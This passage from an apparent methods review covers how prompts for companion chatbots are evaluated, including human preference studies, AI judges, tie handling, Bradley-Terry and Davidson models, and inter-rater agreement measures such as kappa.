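An experiment by the developers suggests that the training mattered a good deal. When they left out the stage that trains agents for their roles, the AI judge's score for empathetic support fell from 72.8 to 65.1 out of 100. But a version fine-tuned only to imitate conversations written by GPT-4o scored below plain prompting, so training doesn't always help.

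The AI judge, GPT-4o, also scored the prompting methods. The table gives their overall scores for users with positive, negative and neutral emotions.

| Method | Positive | Negative | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 58.8 | 55.1 | 58.4 |
| Few-shot | 60.6 | 57.8 | 61.0 |
| Zero-shot chain of thought | 61.8 | 59.9 | 61.9 |
| Few-shot chain of thought | 62.4 | 60.7 | 62.6 |
| Self-consistency | 66.7 | 60.6 | 65.5 |
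| MASCOT | 76.9 | 70.5 | 76.4 |

MASCOT leads few-shot chain of thought by 10 to 15 points, while the differences between prompting methods are much smaller. Adding reasoning to a zero-shot prompt raises the score by 3 to 5 points, and then adding worked examples raises it by less than one point. Self-consistency does better than few-shot chain of thought for positive and neutral emotions but no better for negative ones, which include loneliness.

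A gap of less than one point can be real when averaged over many conversations, but a person comparing two replies would probably struggle to notice it. The human study can't show whether worked examples make a better companion, because its raters never compared prompting methods. To test this, researchers would have to show people replies from the same untrained agents with and without the examples.

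### User-aware knowledge acquisition

*User-Aware Active Knowledge Acquisition for Emotional Support Dialogue* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) came closer to a test of prompting because it left the model's weights unchanged. The system keeps up to three guesses about what the user needs. For the lonely user, these might be sympathy, practical advice or help understanding the colleagues. It then looks up five notes on what worked in earlier practice conversations and drafts four replies. For each draft, the model simulates three responses from a user with each possible need, for a total of up to 36 per turn. The system uses these responses and the notes to choose a reply.

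Three raters compared whole conversations from the new system with conversations from the same model given a simple prompt to act as an experienced psychological assistant. They didn't know which system had produced each conversation. The raters saw 40 pairs for each of two models and two sets of situations. The table shows how often they preferred the new system, alongside the scores an AI judge gave both systems. The scores for ESConv are success rates, and those for Sentient Eval run from 0 to 100.

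| Situations and model | Human preference for the new system | AI-judged score, new system | AI-judged score, simple prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESConv, Seed-1.6-36B | 80% | 52.5% | 21.5% |
| ESConv, Qwen3-235B | 75% | 48.3% | 43.6% |
| Sentient Eval, Seed-1.6-36B | 45% | 73.0 | 59.2 |
| Sentient Eval, Qwen3-235B | 58% | 82.9 | 63.4 |

Human preference for the new system averages 65%, but it differs greatly between the two sets of situations. On Sentient Eval, the raters slightly preferred the simple prompt for Seed-1.6-36B, choosing the new system only 45% of the time, even though the AI judge scored it almost 14 points higher. With only 40 pairs, 45% is too close to an even split to show that the simple prompt was better, but it also gives no sign of the clear improvement that the AI judge found.

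The systems in this comparison also differed in more than their prompts. The new one had notes from practice conversations, four attempts at each reply and far more computation. To separate these effects, Xu and colleagues removed one part at a time and had the AI judge score the results for Qwen3-235B on Sentient Eval. Without the notes, the score fell from 82.9 to 70.5. With the notes but only one attempt at each reply, it fell to 78.1. The notes therefore seem to have contributed more than selecting from four attempts, though the human raters didn't compare these versions.

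The wording of the two prompts also differs in ways unrelated to the method. Both tell the model to resolve the user's problem quickly. But the simple prompt adds that the conversation may end at any time and that the model should not rely on long-term strategies, while the new system's prompt asks for a short, supportive reply. The simple prompt's added warning might well make the model's replies worse. A fairer baseline would use the new system's prompt without the notes, and a second baseline could also generate four candidate replies and choose among them with a simple rule.

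### Several short messages or one reply

People who text a friend often send several short messages in a row. A companion could reply to the lonely user the same way, with "Oh no, again?", "That sounds lonely" and "Is there anyone you could ask tomorrow?" as separate messages. In *Stephanie*, Yang, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested whether this makes a conversation more engaging than putting everything in one message.

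Yang and colleagues had GPT-4 write conversations in two styles, one with a single message per turn and the other with several. Both used the same topics and character descriptions, and GPT-4 was given examples of each style. Three graduate students in English then rated the conversations on a five-point scale. Conversations with one message per turn averaged 2.96 for engagement, and those with several averaged 3.72. When GPT-4 rewrote the conversations with several messages per turn to split the messages further, the average rose to 4.06.

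The comparison between 2.96 and 3.72 nearly isolates the effect of the prompt, since the model and background information were the same. The 4.06 result is harder to interpret because GPT-4 rewrote the conversations on only one side. Having GPT-4 revise the single-message conversations too would show how much of the extra gain came from splitting the messages and how much from revision.

Length probably doesn't explain the result, because turns averaged about 15 words in both sets of conversations. The single-message conversations averaged 13.67 words per message and 1.08 messages per turn, while the rewritten ones averaged 5.87 words per message and 2.51 messages per turn.

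The study is also limited because raters scored conversations instead of choosing between them. GPT-4 wrote both sides of each conversation, so the study didn't test how people experience receiving three messages at once. The researchers also couldn't hide the difference in format, because that was what they were testing. In a further experiment, five people chatted with a fine-tuned Llama 3 model and the original model, and rated the fine-tuned one more engaging, at 3.89 against 3.31. But the two models had different weights, so the result provides little evidence about prompting.

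### When a companion should bring up the past

Companions that remember their users can bring up accurate memories at the wrong time. Guo, He and Quan (2026), in *Before Bringing It Up*, interviewed 14 users of AI companions and virtual characters. One had been happily singing karaoke when a companion asked if she was okay, because she had been in a low mood two days earlier. Others complained instead that a companion ignored something they had deliberately told it.

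Guo and colleagues used the interviews to write a prompt called Reconsider. It directs the model to check whether each memory is still true, whether the user would permit its use, whether it would improve the reply, whether this is the right moment to use it, and how much it shows about the user. The model can then ignore the memory, use it without mentioning it, mention it, or ask the user first.

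A test reported in October 2026 compared the Reconsider prompt with a short set of basic rules. Five models each answered 80 invented scenarios twice, once with each prompt, which produced 400 pairs of answers. Two AI judges then compared the answers within pairs. Because both answers in a pair came from the same model, neither prompt could win by running on a better model.

GPT-6 Pro chose the Reconsider answer in 36.5% of pairs, the basic answer in 21.3%, and neither in the rest, a lead of 15.3 percentage points for Reconsider. With Claude Fable 5.1 as the judge, the lead was 22.8 points. In one scenario, a user who had worried about an exam for two weeks wanted ideas for celebrating that it was over. DeepSeek's basic answer suggested putting the sleeplessness and the fear of failing aside, which brought them up again. Its Reconsider answer just suggested dinner, a film or a walk.

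Reconsider could also make a model too cautious. Another user said that "that thing" was keeping them awake, and the model's notes listed two likely causes, a delayed project and a lease renewal. Grok's basic answer mentioned both. With Reconsider, Grok said it couldn't guess and asked the user to explain. Both judges preferred the basic answer.

The study follows much of the protocol for a fair comparison. Guo and colleagues finished the Reconsider prompt before testing it, gave both prompts the same scenarios and hid which was which. The Reconsider answers were 21% shorter on average, so a preference for long replies can't explain their lead, though a preference for short ones might. But the researchers drew only one answer per prompt for each scenario. They also based the scenarios on the same interviews as the Reconsider prompt, so the test may favour the situations it was written to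 handle.

Much of the benefit may have little to do with memory. Reconsider also contains general advice about conversation, which the basic rules lack. Guo and colleagues removed the memory rules, kept the general advice and compared this version with the full prompt on two models. For DeepSeek, the full prompt led this version by only 10 points with one judge and 9 with the other, whereas it had led the basic rules by 41 and 35. Some of that drop may be due to chance, because the researchers had chosen DeepSeek for its especially large gain.

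Two AI models judged the comparison without any human raters, so the results don't measure what companion users prefer. Guo and colleagues acknowledge this and plan to have experienced users judge the same 400 pairs.

### Whether a win carries over to another model

A prompt that wins on one model may not win on another. Reconsider had a large lead on DeepSeek and Gemini with both judges, but on Claude it led by only 2.5 points with one judge and 5 with the other, which could be due to chance. On GPT, one judge put Reconsider 6 points behind and the other put it 17.5 points ahead. Gu and colleagues' tagging method had the best automatic scores for everyday conversation on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 but came second on the 70-billion-parameter version. They suggest this was because they had tested the prompt on the smaller model and reused it unchanged on the larger one.

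Evidence from other tasks is mixed on whether prompts tuned for one model help others. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) tested prompts tuned for one model, unchanged, on other models. Accuracy on chess puzzles rose in 31 of 49 pairings, fell in 16 and stayed the same in two. *No Loss, No Gain* (2025) found that tuned prompts usually helped other models too, though generally by less. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) found mostly neutral or negative effects, with an average change in accuracy of -1.4%. In *APO-DD* (2026), which is about separating overlapping conversations in a group chat, some prompts that had consistently helped one model did worse than the original prompt on another.

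Marchenko and Somov found the clearest failures to carry over between models. Four tuned prompts significantly improved accuracy for the worst-performing group on the model used to tune them, but none of these gains held on either of two other models, and some turned into significant losses. These figures show that a win on one model is weak evidence of a win on another, but all of these tasks have correct answers, so the figures don't show how often a preference for one companion prompt over another would carry over.

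To test whether a prompt's advantage holds across models, researchers could take two finished companion prompts and run both, unchanged, on several models from different developers. Human raters would compare the prompts within each model, using the same situations and the same question. The researchers should report a win rate for each model, since an average could hide the fact that a prompt helps three models and harms a fourth. They should also test directly whether the win rates differ between models. A prompt that wins 60% of choices on one model and 56% on another might have a statistically significant lead only on the first, even though the two results are close.

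The test should also include a newer version of the original model, because companion apps replace their models and may keep the old prompts. If a prompt loses its lead on the new model, the researchers can revise the wording of both prompts using a separate set of situations, then run the comparison again. If the prompt regains its lead, the method still works but needs different wording. Otherwise, the method may have suited only the old model.

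## How ties are offered, counted and interpreted

A prompt's win rate depends partly on how researchers handle raters who prefer neither reply. Some researchers make every rater choose. Others allow ties, then either exclude them from the win rate or count a tie as half a win for each side. The choice of method can change the win rate by several percentage points. All three methods treat these raters alike, although raters can have very different reasons for preferring neither reply.

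### What a rater may mean by a tie

Suppose five people compare the flattering and candid replies to the lonely user, and all call it a tie, each for a different reason. Ana would be glad to get either reply. Ben finds both canned and would close the app. Chloe likes the warmth of the flattering reply and the honesty of the candid one, and can't rank them. Dev thinks the better reply depends on how the user responds, which the test doesn't show. Erin has judged forty pairs today and no longer reads them.

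A developer should respond differently to each of them. If most raters think like Ana, the cheaper chatbot is good enough, but if they think like Ben, both chatbots need work. The developer could ask raters like Chloe about warmth and honesty separately. The developer should also show Dev more of the conversation and discard Erin's answers.

Dev's problem seems to be common in emotional support. In *Enhancing User Engagement in Socially-Driven Dialogue through Interactive LLM Alignments* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025), two people compared 160 pairs of replies to someone seeking support. Each pair already had a ranking, based on how simulated conversations developed after different replies. When the human raters departed from that ranking, they had often called a tie, perhaps because they couldn't foresee where the conversation would go. In one pair from the dataset, a user who has lost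 interest in studying mentions that they enjoy drawing. One reply asks them to recall a happy moment from drawing, and the other suggests setting aside time to draw. The ranking favours the first, but a reader who sees only the two replies could reasonably prefer either.

A rater who calls every pair a tie is harder to detect than one who always picks the left-hand reply, because ties don't show a preference for either side. Including a few pairs with an obvious winner, as ACUTE-Eval does, would expose such a rater.

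### Four response formats

The table shows four common ways to collect a judgment and how Ana, who likes both replies, and Ben, who dislikes both, would respond to each.

| Format | Possible answers | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | A or B | Picks one, perhaps at random | Picks one, perhaps at random |
| Tie button | A, B or tie | Tie | Tie |
| Tie and "both bad" buttons | A, B, tie or both bad | Tie | Both bad |
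| Five-point scale | A much better, A slightly better, about the same, B slightly better, B much better | About the same | About the same |

A forced choice, which ACUTE-Eval and *G-Long* use, picks up slight leanings that a rater might otherwise report as a tie. It also adds some noise from raters with no leaning at all. Suppose 40% of raters have no preference, and three-quarters of the rest prefer the candid reply. With a tie button, the candid reply wins 75% of the judgments that aren't ties. With a forced choice, the undecided raters split about evenly, so the candid reply's win rate falls to about 65%.

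Tie rates can depend heavily on the test format, and a tie can hide a difference between two answers. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) tested an AI judge on the same 7,000 pairs of answers in two formats. When the judge scored each answer separately, 59.8% of the pairs tied, compared with 3.9% when it compared the two answers directly. In 3,662 of the pairs with equal scores, a reference measure favoured one answer, and the direct comparison agreed with it 78.5% of the time. People who feel undecided may not pick the favoured answer as often as this judge did.

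People without a preference may still choose a side when they have a tie button. Food researchers have tested this by serving people two identical samples. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2008) used potato chips, orange juice and chocolate chip cookies in *Paired preference tests using placebo pairs and different response options*. Most people reported a preference, even when they could answer "no preference." Asking people how much they liked each sample produced somewhat fewer of these false preferences.

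*Paired Preference Tests* (Sung, Lee and colleagues, 2011) describes using identical pairs to get a baseline for the real comparison and to identify people who avoid the "no preference" option. Chatbot raters would notice if they were shown the same reply twice, so researchers could instead get a baseline by showing two replies generated from the same prompt. A rater may have a good reason to prefer one of them, since the words differ, but the preference can't come from a difference between prompts.

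A baseline can also show whether raters are indifferent or divided. Suppose that on baseline pairs, where both replies come from the same prompt, 40% of raters choose each reply and 20% call a tie. On the flattering and candid replies, 48% choose each and only 4% call a tie. Neither reply leads in either comparison, but the drop in ties suggests that raters notice the difference between flattery and candour and disagree about which they like. The baseline needs plenty of data, though. Christensen, Ennis and colleagues (2014), in *Paired preference data with a no-preference option*, found that one earlier test for such comparisons gave too many false positives unless the baseline came from a very large sample.

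### The "both bad" button

Chatbot Arena, later known as LMArena, added a "both are bad" button in April 2023. The site lets visitors decide whether two responses are tied or both below their standards. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* counted 1.8 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024, of which 18.7% were ties and 17.0% were "both are bad." A single tie button would have combined these into a tie rate of nearly 36%.

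The same researchers also tracked pairs of models that stayed unchanged while people kept voting on them. The share of "both bad" votes on a given pair rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, while the share of ties hardly changed. In 14 pairs with many votes in both 2023 and 2024, the average share of "both bad" votes rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. Individual visitors became harsher over time, and newcomers in 2024 were harsher from their first vote than newcomers in 2023. The most likely explanation is that better models elsewhere had raised people's standards.

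In a companion study that runs for months, a rise in "both bad" votes therefore doesn't show that the chatbot got worse. Researchers can check by keeping a few unchanged chatbots in the test and measuring how votes on them shift. On Chatbot Arena, adjusting for this shift cut the average monthly rise for frequently judged models from 1.40 points to 0.19.

Ben dislikes both replies, but he may dislike one more, and a "both bad" vote doesn't record that. On Chatbot Arena, the additional "both bad" votes replaced votes for a winner rather than ties, so some of these visitors probably did have a preference. A safer design would ask Ben which reply is better, then ask separately whether either is good enough.

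### Five-point scales

A five-point scale lets a judge separate a slight preference from a strong one. *HEART* (2026), which compares replies by people and language models to the same emotional-support conversations, describes a version without a midpoint. The judge picks a winner and then rates the strength of the win from one plus sign to five. A single plus is close to a tie but still records which way the judge leaned.

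*HEART* weights each win by its strength rating when it ranks the systems, so a win with five plus signs counts five times as much as a win with one. This helps if everyone uses the plus signs in the same way. But if Ana gives five for any clear preference and Ben never goes above two, Ana has much more influence on the ranking, even if they feel equally strongly.

*HEART* is also unclear about how it handled ties. Its methods section rules them out, but its results include them. When human raters compared human replies with model replies, they preferred the model's 46.8% of the time and the human's 35.8%, and 17.4% of judgments were ties. The raters' screen may have had a neutral midpoint that the methods section doesn't mention. The model's win rate is 56.7% if ties are excluded and 55.5% if each tie counts as half a win. As a share of all judgments it is 46.8%, which a reader who sees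 only that figure could mistake for a loss to the human replies.

### Counting the CounselPlex judgments

In the human test in *CounselPlex*, five raters each judged the same 20 pairs, giving 100 judgments. CounselPlex won 52 against a baseline trained on the same conversations, lost 33 and tied 15.

| Treatment of the 15 ties | Calculation | CounselPlex's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Count them in the total only | 52 of 100 | 52.0% |
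| Leave them out | 52 of 85 | 61.2% |
| Give each side half a win | 59.5 of 100 | 59.5% |
| Give each side a full win | 67 of 115 | 58.3% |

*A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms* (2022) lists the last three as the standard treatments. Readers may mistake the 52% figure for a near-even split if they assume that the baseline won the other 48%. The 61.2% figure, which *CounselPlex* reports, covers only the judgments in which a rater had a preference. The 59.5% figure estimates the result of a forced choice if raters had settled their ties at random. Even if every tied judgment had gone to the baseline, CounselPlex would still have led by 52% to 48%.

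For a single pair of chatbots, leaving ties out and splitting them equally always give the same winner. When researchers compare several prompts with a common baseline, however, the two methods can rank the prompts differently. Suppose a reasoning prompt wins 30 judgments, loses 10 and ties 60, while a persona prompt wins 65, loses 35 and never ties. Leaving ties out puts the reasoning prompt ahead, 75% to 65%. Counting each tie as half a win puts the persona prompt ahead, 65% to 60%. A developer couldn't learn from either percentage alone that the reasoning prompt seldom makes a reply worse but usually makes no noticeable difference.

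A sign test, which leaves out the ties, measures how easily chance could produce CounselPlex's 52 to 33 lead. A fair coin tossed 85 times would split at least this unevenly, in either direction, about 5% of the time (p ≈ 0.05), which is at the usual threshold for statistical significance.

That calculation treats the 85 judgments as independent, but they aren't, because each rater made up to 20 of them and each pair of replies received up to five. If one CounselPlex reply was unusually good, it could win five judgments at once. *CounselPlex* instead treats each rater as a single result. All five raters preferred CounselPlex more often than the baseline, which gives p = 0.0625, the lowest value this test can produce with five raters. The test avoids counting one person's taste up to 20 times, but it doesn't show whether the result would hold for a different set of 20 pairs.

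The raters also differed in how readily they called a tie. On the same 20 pairs, one rater called six ties and another called none. The rater with six ties chose CounselPlex in 9 of the remaining 14 pairs, or 64%, while the rater with none chose it in 11 of 20, or 55%. Some of that gap may reflect which pairs each rater was willing to decide, rather than how much they liked CounselPlex. Differences in how often raters call ties also affect measures of agreement between them.

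*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) deliberately leaves out ties and calls this a best case, because a judgment with a winner carries the most information about which system is ahead. Its estimates therefore apply only to judgments with a winner, and a study in which raters call many ties has to collect more judgments in total to get as many with a winner.

### The Bradley-Terry model

In the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, the chance that one chatbot beats another depends on their strengths. If chatbot A has strength a and chatbot B has strength b, then:

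P(A beats B) = e^a / (e^a + e^b)

If a and b are the strengths of chatbots A and B, the odds that A wins are e^(a − b) to 1, where e is about 2.718. Only the difference between the strengths matters, and equal strengths give each chatbot a 50% chance of winning. CounselPlex won 52 judgments and lost 33, which is odds of 1.58 to 1. The natural logarithm of 1.58 is 0.45, so CounselPlex's strength is 0.45 higher than the baseline's.

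The model can also predict results for pairs of chatbots that raters have never compared. If A beats B twice as often as it loses, and B does the same against C, the model predicts that A will beat C four times as often as it loses. This works only if a single strength score for each chatbot describes people's preferences well. It would fail if, for example, raters liked A's humour when they saw it beside B but found it grating beside C.

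The Bradley-Terry formula doesn't allow for ties, so researchers have to drop them or convert them into wins before using it. *Confidence and Stability of Global and Pairwise Scores in NLP Evaluation* (2025) found that Bradley-Terry rankings performed poorly when a large share of comparisons were draws. The effect generally depended on how close the models were and how many comparisons the researchers had.

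### Davidson's extension

In 1970 Roger Davidson added ties to the model. Petrova and colleagues use his version in HUMAINE, their large study of people's preferences among language models. They write it with two quantities, η (eta) for the advantage of chatbot A over chatbot B and ν (nu) for the general tendency to call a tie.

P(A wins) = e^η / Z

P(tie) = ν / Z

P(B wins) = e^−η / Z

Z is the sum of the three top lines, e^η + ν + e^−η, and makes the probabilities add up to 1.

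For a single pair of chatbots, η and ν can be calculated directly from the counts. Dividing the first probability by the third gives e^(2η), which must equal wins divided by losses. For CounselPlex this ratio is 52/33, or 1.58, and half its natural logarithm gives η ≈ 0.23. The value of ν is the number of ties divided by the square root of wins times losses, which is 15/√(52 × 33), or about 0.36. With these values, the formulas return 52%, 15% and 33%.

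The η of 0.23 describes the same lead as the Bradley-Terry difference of 0.45. It is half as large because this version places the two chatbots at η and −η, which are 2η apart. Readers should check which version each paper uses before comparing strengths between papers.

With ν at 0.36, two equally good chatbots would tie in about 15.3% of judgments (ν / (2 + ν)). The model predicts fewer ties as the gap between the chatbots grows, but the decline is slow at first. CounselPlex's lead lowers the expected tie rate only from 15.3% to 15%. If a chatbot won 88% of the judgments that had a winner, the expected tie rate would still be 10.5%.

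The model can always fit the results for one pair exactly, because it has two adjustable numbers and the three percentages must add up to 100. An exact fit to one pair is therefore no evidence for the model. Data can contradict the model only when researchers apply the same ν to many pairs. Ties then also influence the ranking, because a tie counts as some evidence that two chatbots are close.

Other models make different assumptions about ties. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024), which is about training language models on preferences, compares Davidson's model with an earlier one by Rao and Kupper. In Davidson's model, the ratio of wins to losses depends only on the two strengths, however often people tie. Rao and Kupper's model in effect assumes that raters name a winner only when they perceive a difference above some threshold. For the CounselPlex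 counts, Rao and Kupper's model implies that CounselPlex would win 59.7% of judgments if raters had to choose, while Davidson's implies 61.2%. The estimates are close because there are few ties.

*A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms* tested Davidson's model on comparisons of machine-learning algorithms and found that it fitted clearly worse than simpler treatments of ties. The comparison may have favored the simpler treatments, since they don't have to predict ties.

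### HUMAINE's five questions

HUMAINE shows how much the tie rate can depend on the question asked. Petrova and colleagues recruited 23,404 people in the US and UK, balanced across groups defined by age, ethnicity and politics, to compare 28 language models. Each participant chose a topic and sent every message to two unnamed models side by side. They had to exchange at least three turns before judging, and the median conversation had six.

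Participants then answered five questions, each time choosing one model or a tie. One was about the overall winner, and the other four covered task performance and reasoning, communication style, how smoothly the model adapted to the conversation, and trust, ethics and safety. Petrova and colleagues had derived these four qualities from a pilot study in which 514 people rated models on 30 separate measures. The main study produced 119,890 answers, or about 24,000 for each question.

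10% of participants called a tie on the overall winner, but 65% did on trust, ethics and safety. In Davidson's model, if the two chatbots were equally good, these rates would correspond to a tie parameter ν of about 0.22 for the overall winner and 3.7 for trust. The trust ranking is therefore based on roughly 8,400 judgments with a winner, compared with about 21,600 for the overall ranking.

Tie rates also rose with age. Among participants aged 18 to 34, 9.7% of judgments were ties, compared with 12.5% among those aged 55 and over. The rate rose from 32% to 39% on task performance but stayed between 17% and 20% on communication style in every age group. Petrova and colleagues suggest that older people may have a different idea of what an AI model should do for them. A study of companion chatbots that recruits mostly young people could therefore find fewer ties than it would among the chatbots'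 eventual users.

Petrova and colleagues give two possible explanations for the 65%. The models may have become about equally safe, in which case most participants chose a tie for the same reason as Ana. Or trust may be hard to judge in this kind of test, because an open conversation on a topic of the participant's choice seldom reveals a difference. In that case, those participants were more like Dev, who can't tell. The researchers lean towards the second explanation and recommend scenarios designed to test trust, such as requests for high-stakes advice.

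The conversations support that second reading. Someone who asks two models how to roast a chicken learns little about the ethics of either. The question also covers reliability, transparency, ethical conduct and safety together, so a participant who found one model more open and the other more cautious might have called a tie for Chloe's reason. A "can't tell" button would have helped to separate these cases, as would asking the same question about conversations in which one model had clearly done something untrustworthy.

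HUMAINE isn't a sample of companion conversations. When Petrova and colleagues had GPT-4.1 classify its conversations, 71.5% were requests for information and 10.5% were requests for personal advice. A lonely user who reads "You've always got me" has more evidence for judging trust than a user who reads a recipe, so ties on trust might be less common in companion conversations. But they might remain common if users need weeks to find out whether a chatbot deserves their trust. Petrova and colleagues have released their data, so other researchers could start by checking whether the personal advice conversations produced fewer ties on trust than the rest.

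### Draws on easy questions

Davidson's model treats a tie as a sign that two chatbots are close. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) questioned that assumption using votes from three public comparison sites run by Chatbot Arena. The largest dataset had 106,000 votes on text conversations. The others covered models that search the web and models that can interpret images. In each dataset, 30% to 40% of the votes were draws.

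Leaderboards often update their ratings after each vote, as in chess. The winner takes points from the loser, and a draw moves the two ratings closer together. Tang and colleagues went through the votes in date order, predicting each result from the current ratings before updating them. They tried this with four rating systems, each with and without the updates for draws.

Skipping rating updates for draws improved predictions by about 1% to 3% in relative terms, even though draws were still among the outcomes to be predicted. The absolute gains were small. On the web-search data, for example, the accuracy of the Elo system used in chess rose from 43.9% to 45.0%. Skipping the same number of updates at random made almost no difference, so the gain didn't come simply from using less data.

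Tang and colleagues then had GPT-4.1 rate 3,000 of the text queries for difficulty and subjectivity. Draws were 37% more likely on the easiest queries and 35% more likely on the most objective ones. For example, two good models asked for the capital of France will both say Paris. The gap between the two models' ratings had little effect on the draw rate, except that draws were slightly rarer between the most unequal models.

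The finding on close ratings is weaker evidence against Davidson's model than it may seem. Suppose two equal models tie 35% of the time. If one improved enough to win 70% of the votes that had a winner, Davidson's model predicts that they would still tie 33% of the time. A difference that small would be hard to see in the data, so the results are consistent with ties depending slightly on how close the models are and much more on the query.

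It is also unclear whether these draws include "both bad" votes. Tang and colleagues coded every vote as a win, a loss or a draw, and ties and "both bad" votes together made up a similar share of the earlier Chatbot Arena data, nearly 36%. If the draws do include "both bad" votes, they combine easy queries that both models answered well with hard ones that both got wrong.

Objective queries probably explain fewer of the ties between companion chatbots, because a message like "Everyone went to lunch without me again" has no correct answer for both to give. In Tang and colleagues' data, the most subjective queries produced a winner more often than usual, possibly because people have stronger feelings about creative work. If companion talk is similar, fewer of its ties will come from identical answers and more from raters like Chloe or Dev.

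Companion talk is full of easy messages. Almost any chatbot can reply decently when a user writes "Night, talk tomorrow!", so a test with many greetings and goodnights will probably have a high tie rate, even if one chatbot is much better at responding to a user who has had a bad day. Researchers could report ties separately for small talk and emotional conversations.

Tie rates from existing studies don't settle whether raters call fewer ties on emotional-support conversations than on informational ones. Raters called ties in 15% of judgments in *CounselPlex* and 17.4% in *HEART*, which both use emotional-support conversations, compared with 30% to 40% on the arena sites. The difference is in the expected direction, but the studies also used different answer buttons, raters and models. And in HUMAINE, where most people wanted information, only 10% called a tie on the overall winner. A fair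 test would give the same raters the same buttons for both kinds of conversation.

### What to report

The most useful results to publish are the numbers of wins, losses and ties for each question. Readers can calculate any of the win rates from these counts, but they can't work out the other rates from a single one such as "61.2%." If the test had a "both bad" or "can't tell" button, researchers should count those answers separately. They should also give the exact wording of the options, since different people may choose "tie," "about the same" and "no preference."

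Researchers should choose the main treatment of ties before they see the results, so they can't pick whichever one favors their system. They can then add the result under another treatment. For *CounselPlex*, a full report would give 52 wins, 33 losses and 15 ties in 100 judgments, for a win rate of 61.2% without ties or 59.5% with each tie counted as half a win. When two treatments rank several prompts differently, the researchers should show both rankings.

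Reports should also give the number of ties per rater, as *CounselPlex* does, because a high tie rate could come from one tired person. Ties would be more informative if researchers asked raters who called one whether both replies were good, both were bad, each was better in some way, or it was too early to tell. This question adds a few seconds to each tied judgment, and asking it for only a sample of ties would still show whether most come from people like Ana or people like Ben.

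## How far raters agree with one another and with AI judges

A win rate doesn't show whether the raters agreed. Suppose ten people judge the same 100 pairs of flattering and candid replies, and the candid replies win 60% of the judgments. All ten may have preferred the candid reply in the same 60 pairs and the flattering one in the other 40. A developer could then read those 40 pairs to learn when raters dislike candour. Or the raters may have split six to four on every pair. Then no pair is more instructive than another, and the developer needs to know whether four people in ten prefer flattery or many raters were guessing.

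### Agreement beyond chance

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of pairs on which two raters give the same answer. Suppose Farah and Greg judge the same 100 pairs of replies, with these results.

| | Greg prefers candid | Greg prefers flattering | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farah prefers candid | 50 | 20 | 70 |
| Farah prefers flattering | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

Farah and Greg agree on 70 of the 100 pairs, a raw agreement of 70%. But they would often have agreed even if their choices were unrelated. Farah picks the candid reply 70% of the time and Greg 60%, so by chance they would both pick it in 42% of pairs (70% of 60%). They would both pick the flattering reply in another 12% (30% of 40%). The agreement expected by chance is therefore 54%.

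Chance-corrected measures compare the observed agreement with this expected figure:

(observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

For Farah and Greg, that is (0.70 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54), or about 0.35. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the amount of agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means less than that.

This version is Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen published in 1960. It works for two raters who judge the same items, and it calculates the expected agreement from how often each rater gives each answer. Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to more raters, who can be different people for different items. It counts how often pairs of raters match on each item and calculates the expected agreement from everyone's answers combined. Farah and Greg together chose the candid reply 65% of the time, so the expected agreement is 54.5% and Fleiss' kappa is 0.34.

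Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

For a choice between two replies, alpha gives the same result as the formula above, apart from a small correction for sample size. It is more flexible because it allows for missing answers and can account for how far apart two ratings are. The interval version squares the gap between ratings, so a 4 against a 5 counts as 1 unit of disagreement and a 1 against a 5 counts as 16.

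All of these measures can be misleading when one answer is very common. If two raters each prefer the candid reply 95% of the time, they would be expected to agree on 90.5% of pairs by chance. They could agree on 91% and still have a kappa of only 0.05. If both always prefer the candid reply, the formula becomes zero divided by zero. Kappa can therefore be near zero even when raters strongly prefer one chatbot, so researchers should report raw agreement and the share of each answer alongside it.

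### Whether raters agree with themselves

Researchers measure agreement between raters by having several people judge each pair. Self-consistency is a separate measure of how often one rater gives the same answer to the same pair twice. To measure it, researchers show the rater a pair again later in the session, after enough other pairs that the rater probably won't remember the first answer.

Researchers can check a rater's consistency by showing the same pair of replies again, either in the same order or with the sides swapped. A rater who always picks the left-hand reply will be perfectly consistent if the order stays the same but will contradict the first answer every time if the sides are swapped. A swapped repeat is therefore the better test, although a few repeats in the original order help show how much of the inconsistency comes from position.

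Self-consistency helps explain why two raters disagree. Suppose Farah and Greg have the same taste, but each picks the wrong reply on 20% of pairs through haste or doubt. They agree when neither slips (64% of pairs) and when both do (4%), or 68% in total. Farah would also agree with herself 68% of the time if she judged the pairs again. But if she agreed with herself on 90% of pairs and with Greg on only 60%, slips of this kind couldn't explain the gap, and the two would be looking for different things in a reply.

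### MASCOT's second human study

In the second human study in *MASCOT*, the paper's system clearly won overall, but the raters showed no measurable agreement with one another. Twenty people compared the system's conversations with those from few-shot chain of thought, the prompting method it had also beaten in the first study. Each person judged ten comparisons without knowing which system was which, and two people judged each of the 100 comparisons.

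MASCOT won 151 of the 200 judgments (75.5%), and both raters preferred it in 57 of the 100 comparisons. Those 57 comparisons account for 114 of its wins, so the other 37 came from comparisons in which only one rater preferred it. The study's protocol mentions no tie button, and its significance test treats all 200 judgments as choices between the two systems. If every rater picked a side, the raters split in those 37 comparisons and both preferred the rival in the remaining 6.

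The raters agreed in 63 of 100 comparisons. The table compares these counts with those expected if each rater had a 75.5% chance of choosing MASCOT, regardless of the conversation.

| | Both chose MASCOT | Raters split | Both chose the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | 57 | 37 | 6 |
| Expected by chance | 57.0 | 37.0 | 6.0 |

The raters agreed almost exactly as often as they would by chance, so kappa is about zero. Knowing that one rater preferred the rival in a comparison would not help predict the other rater's choice.

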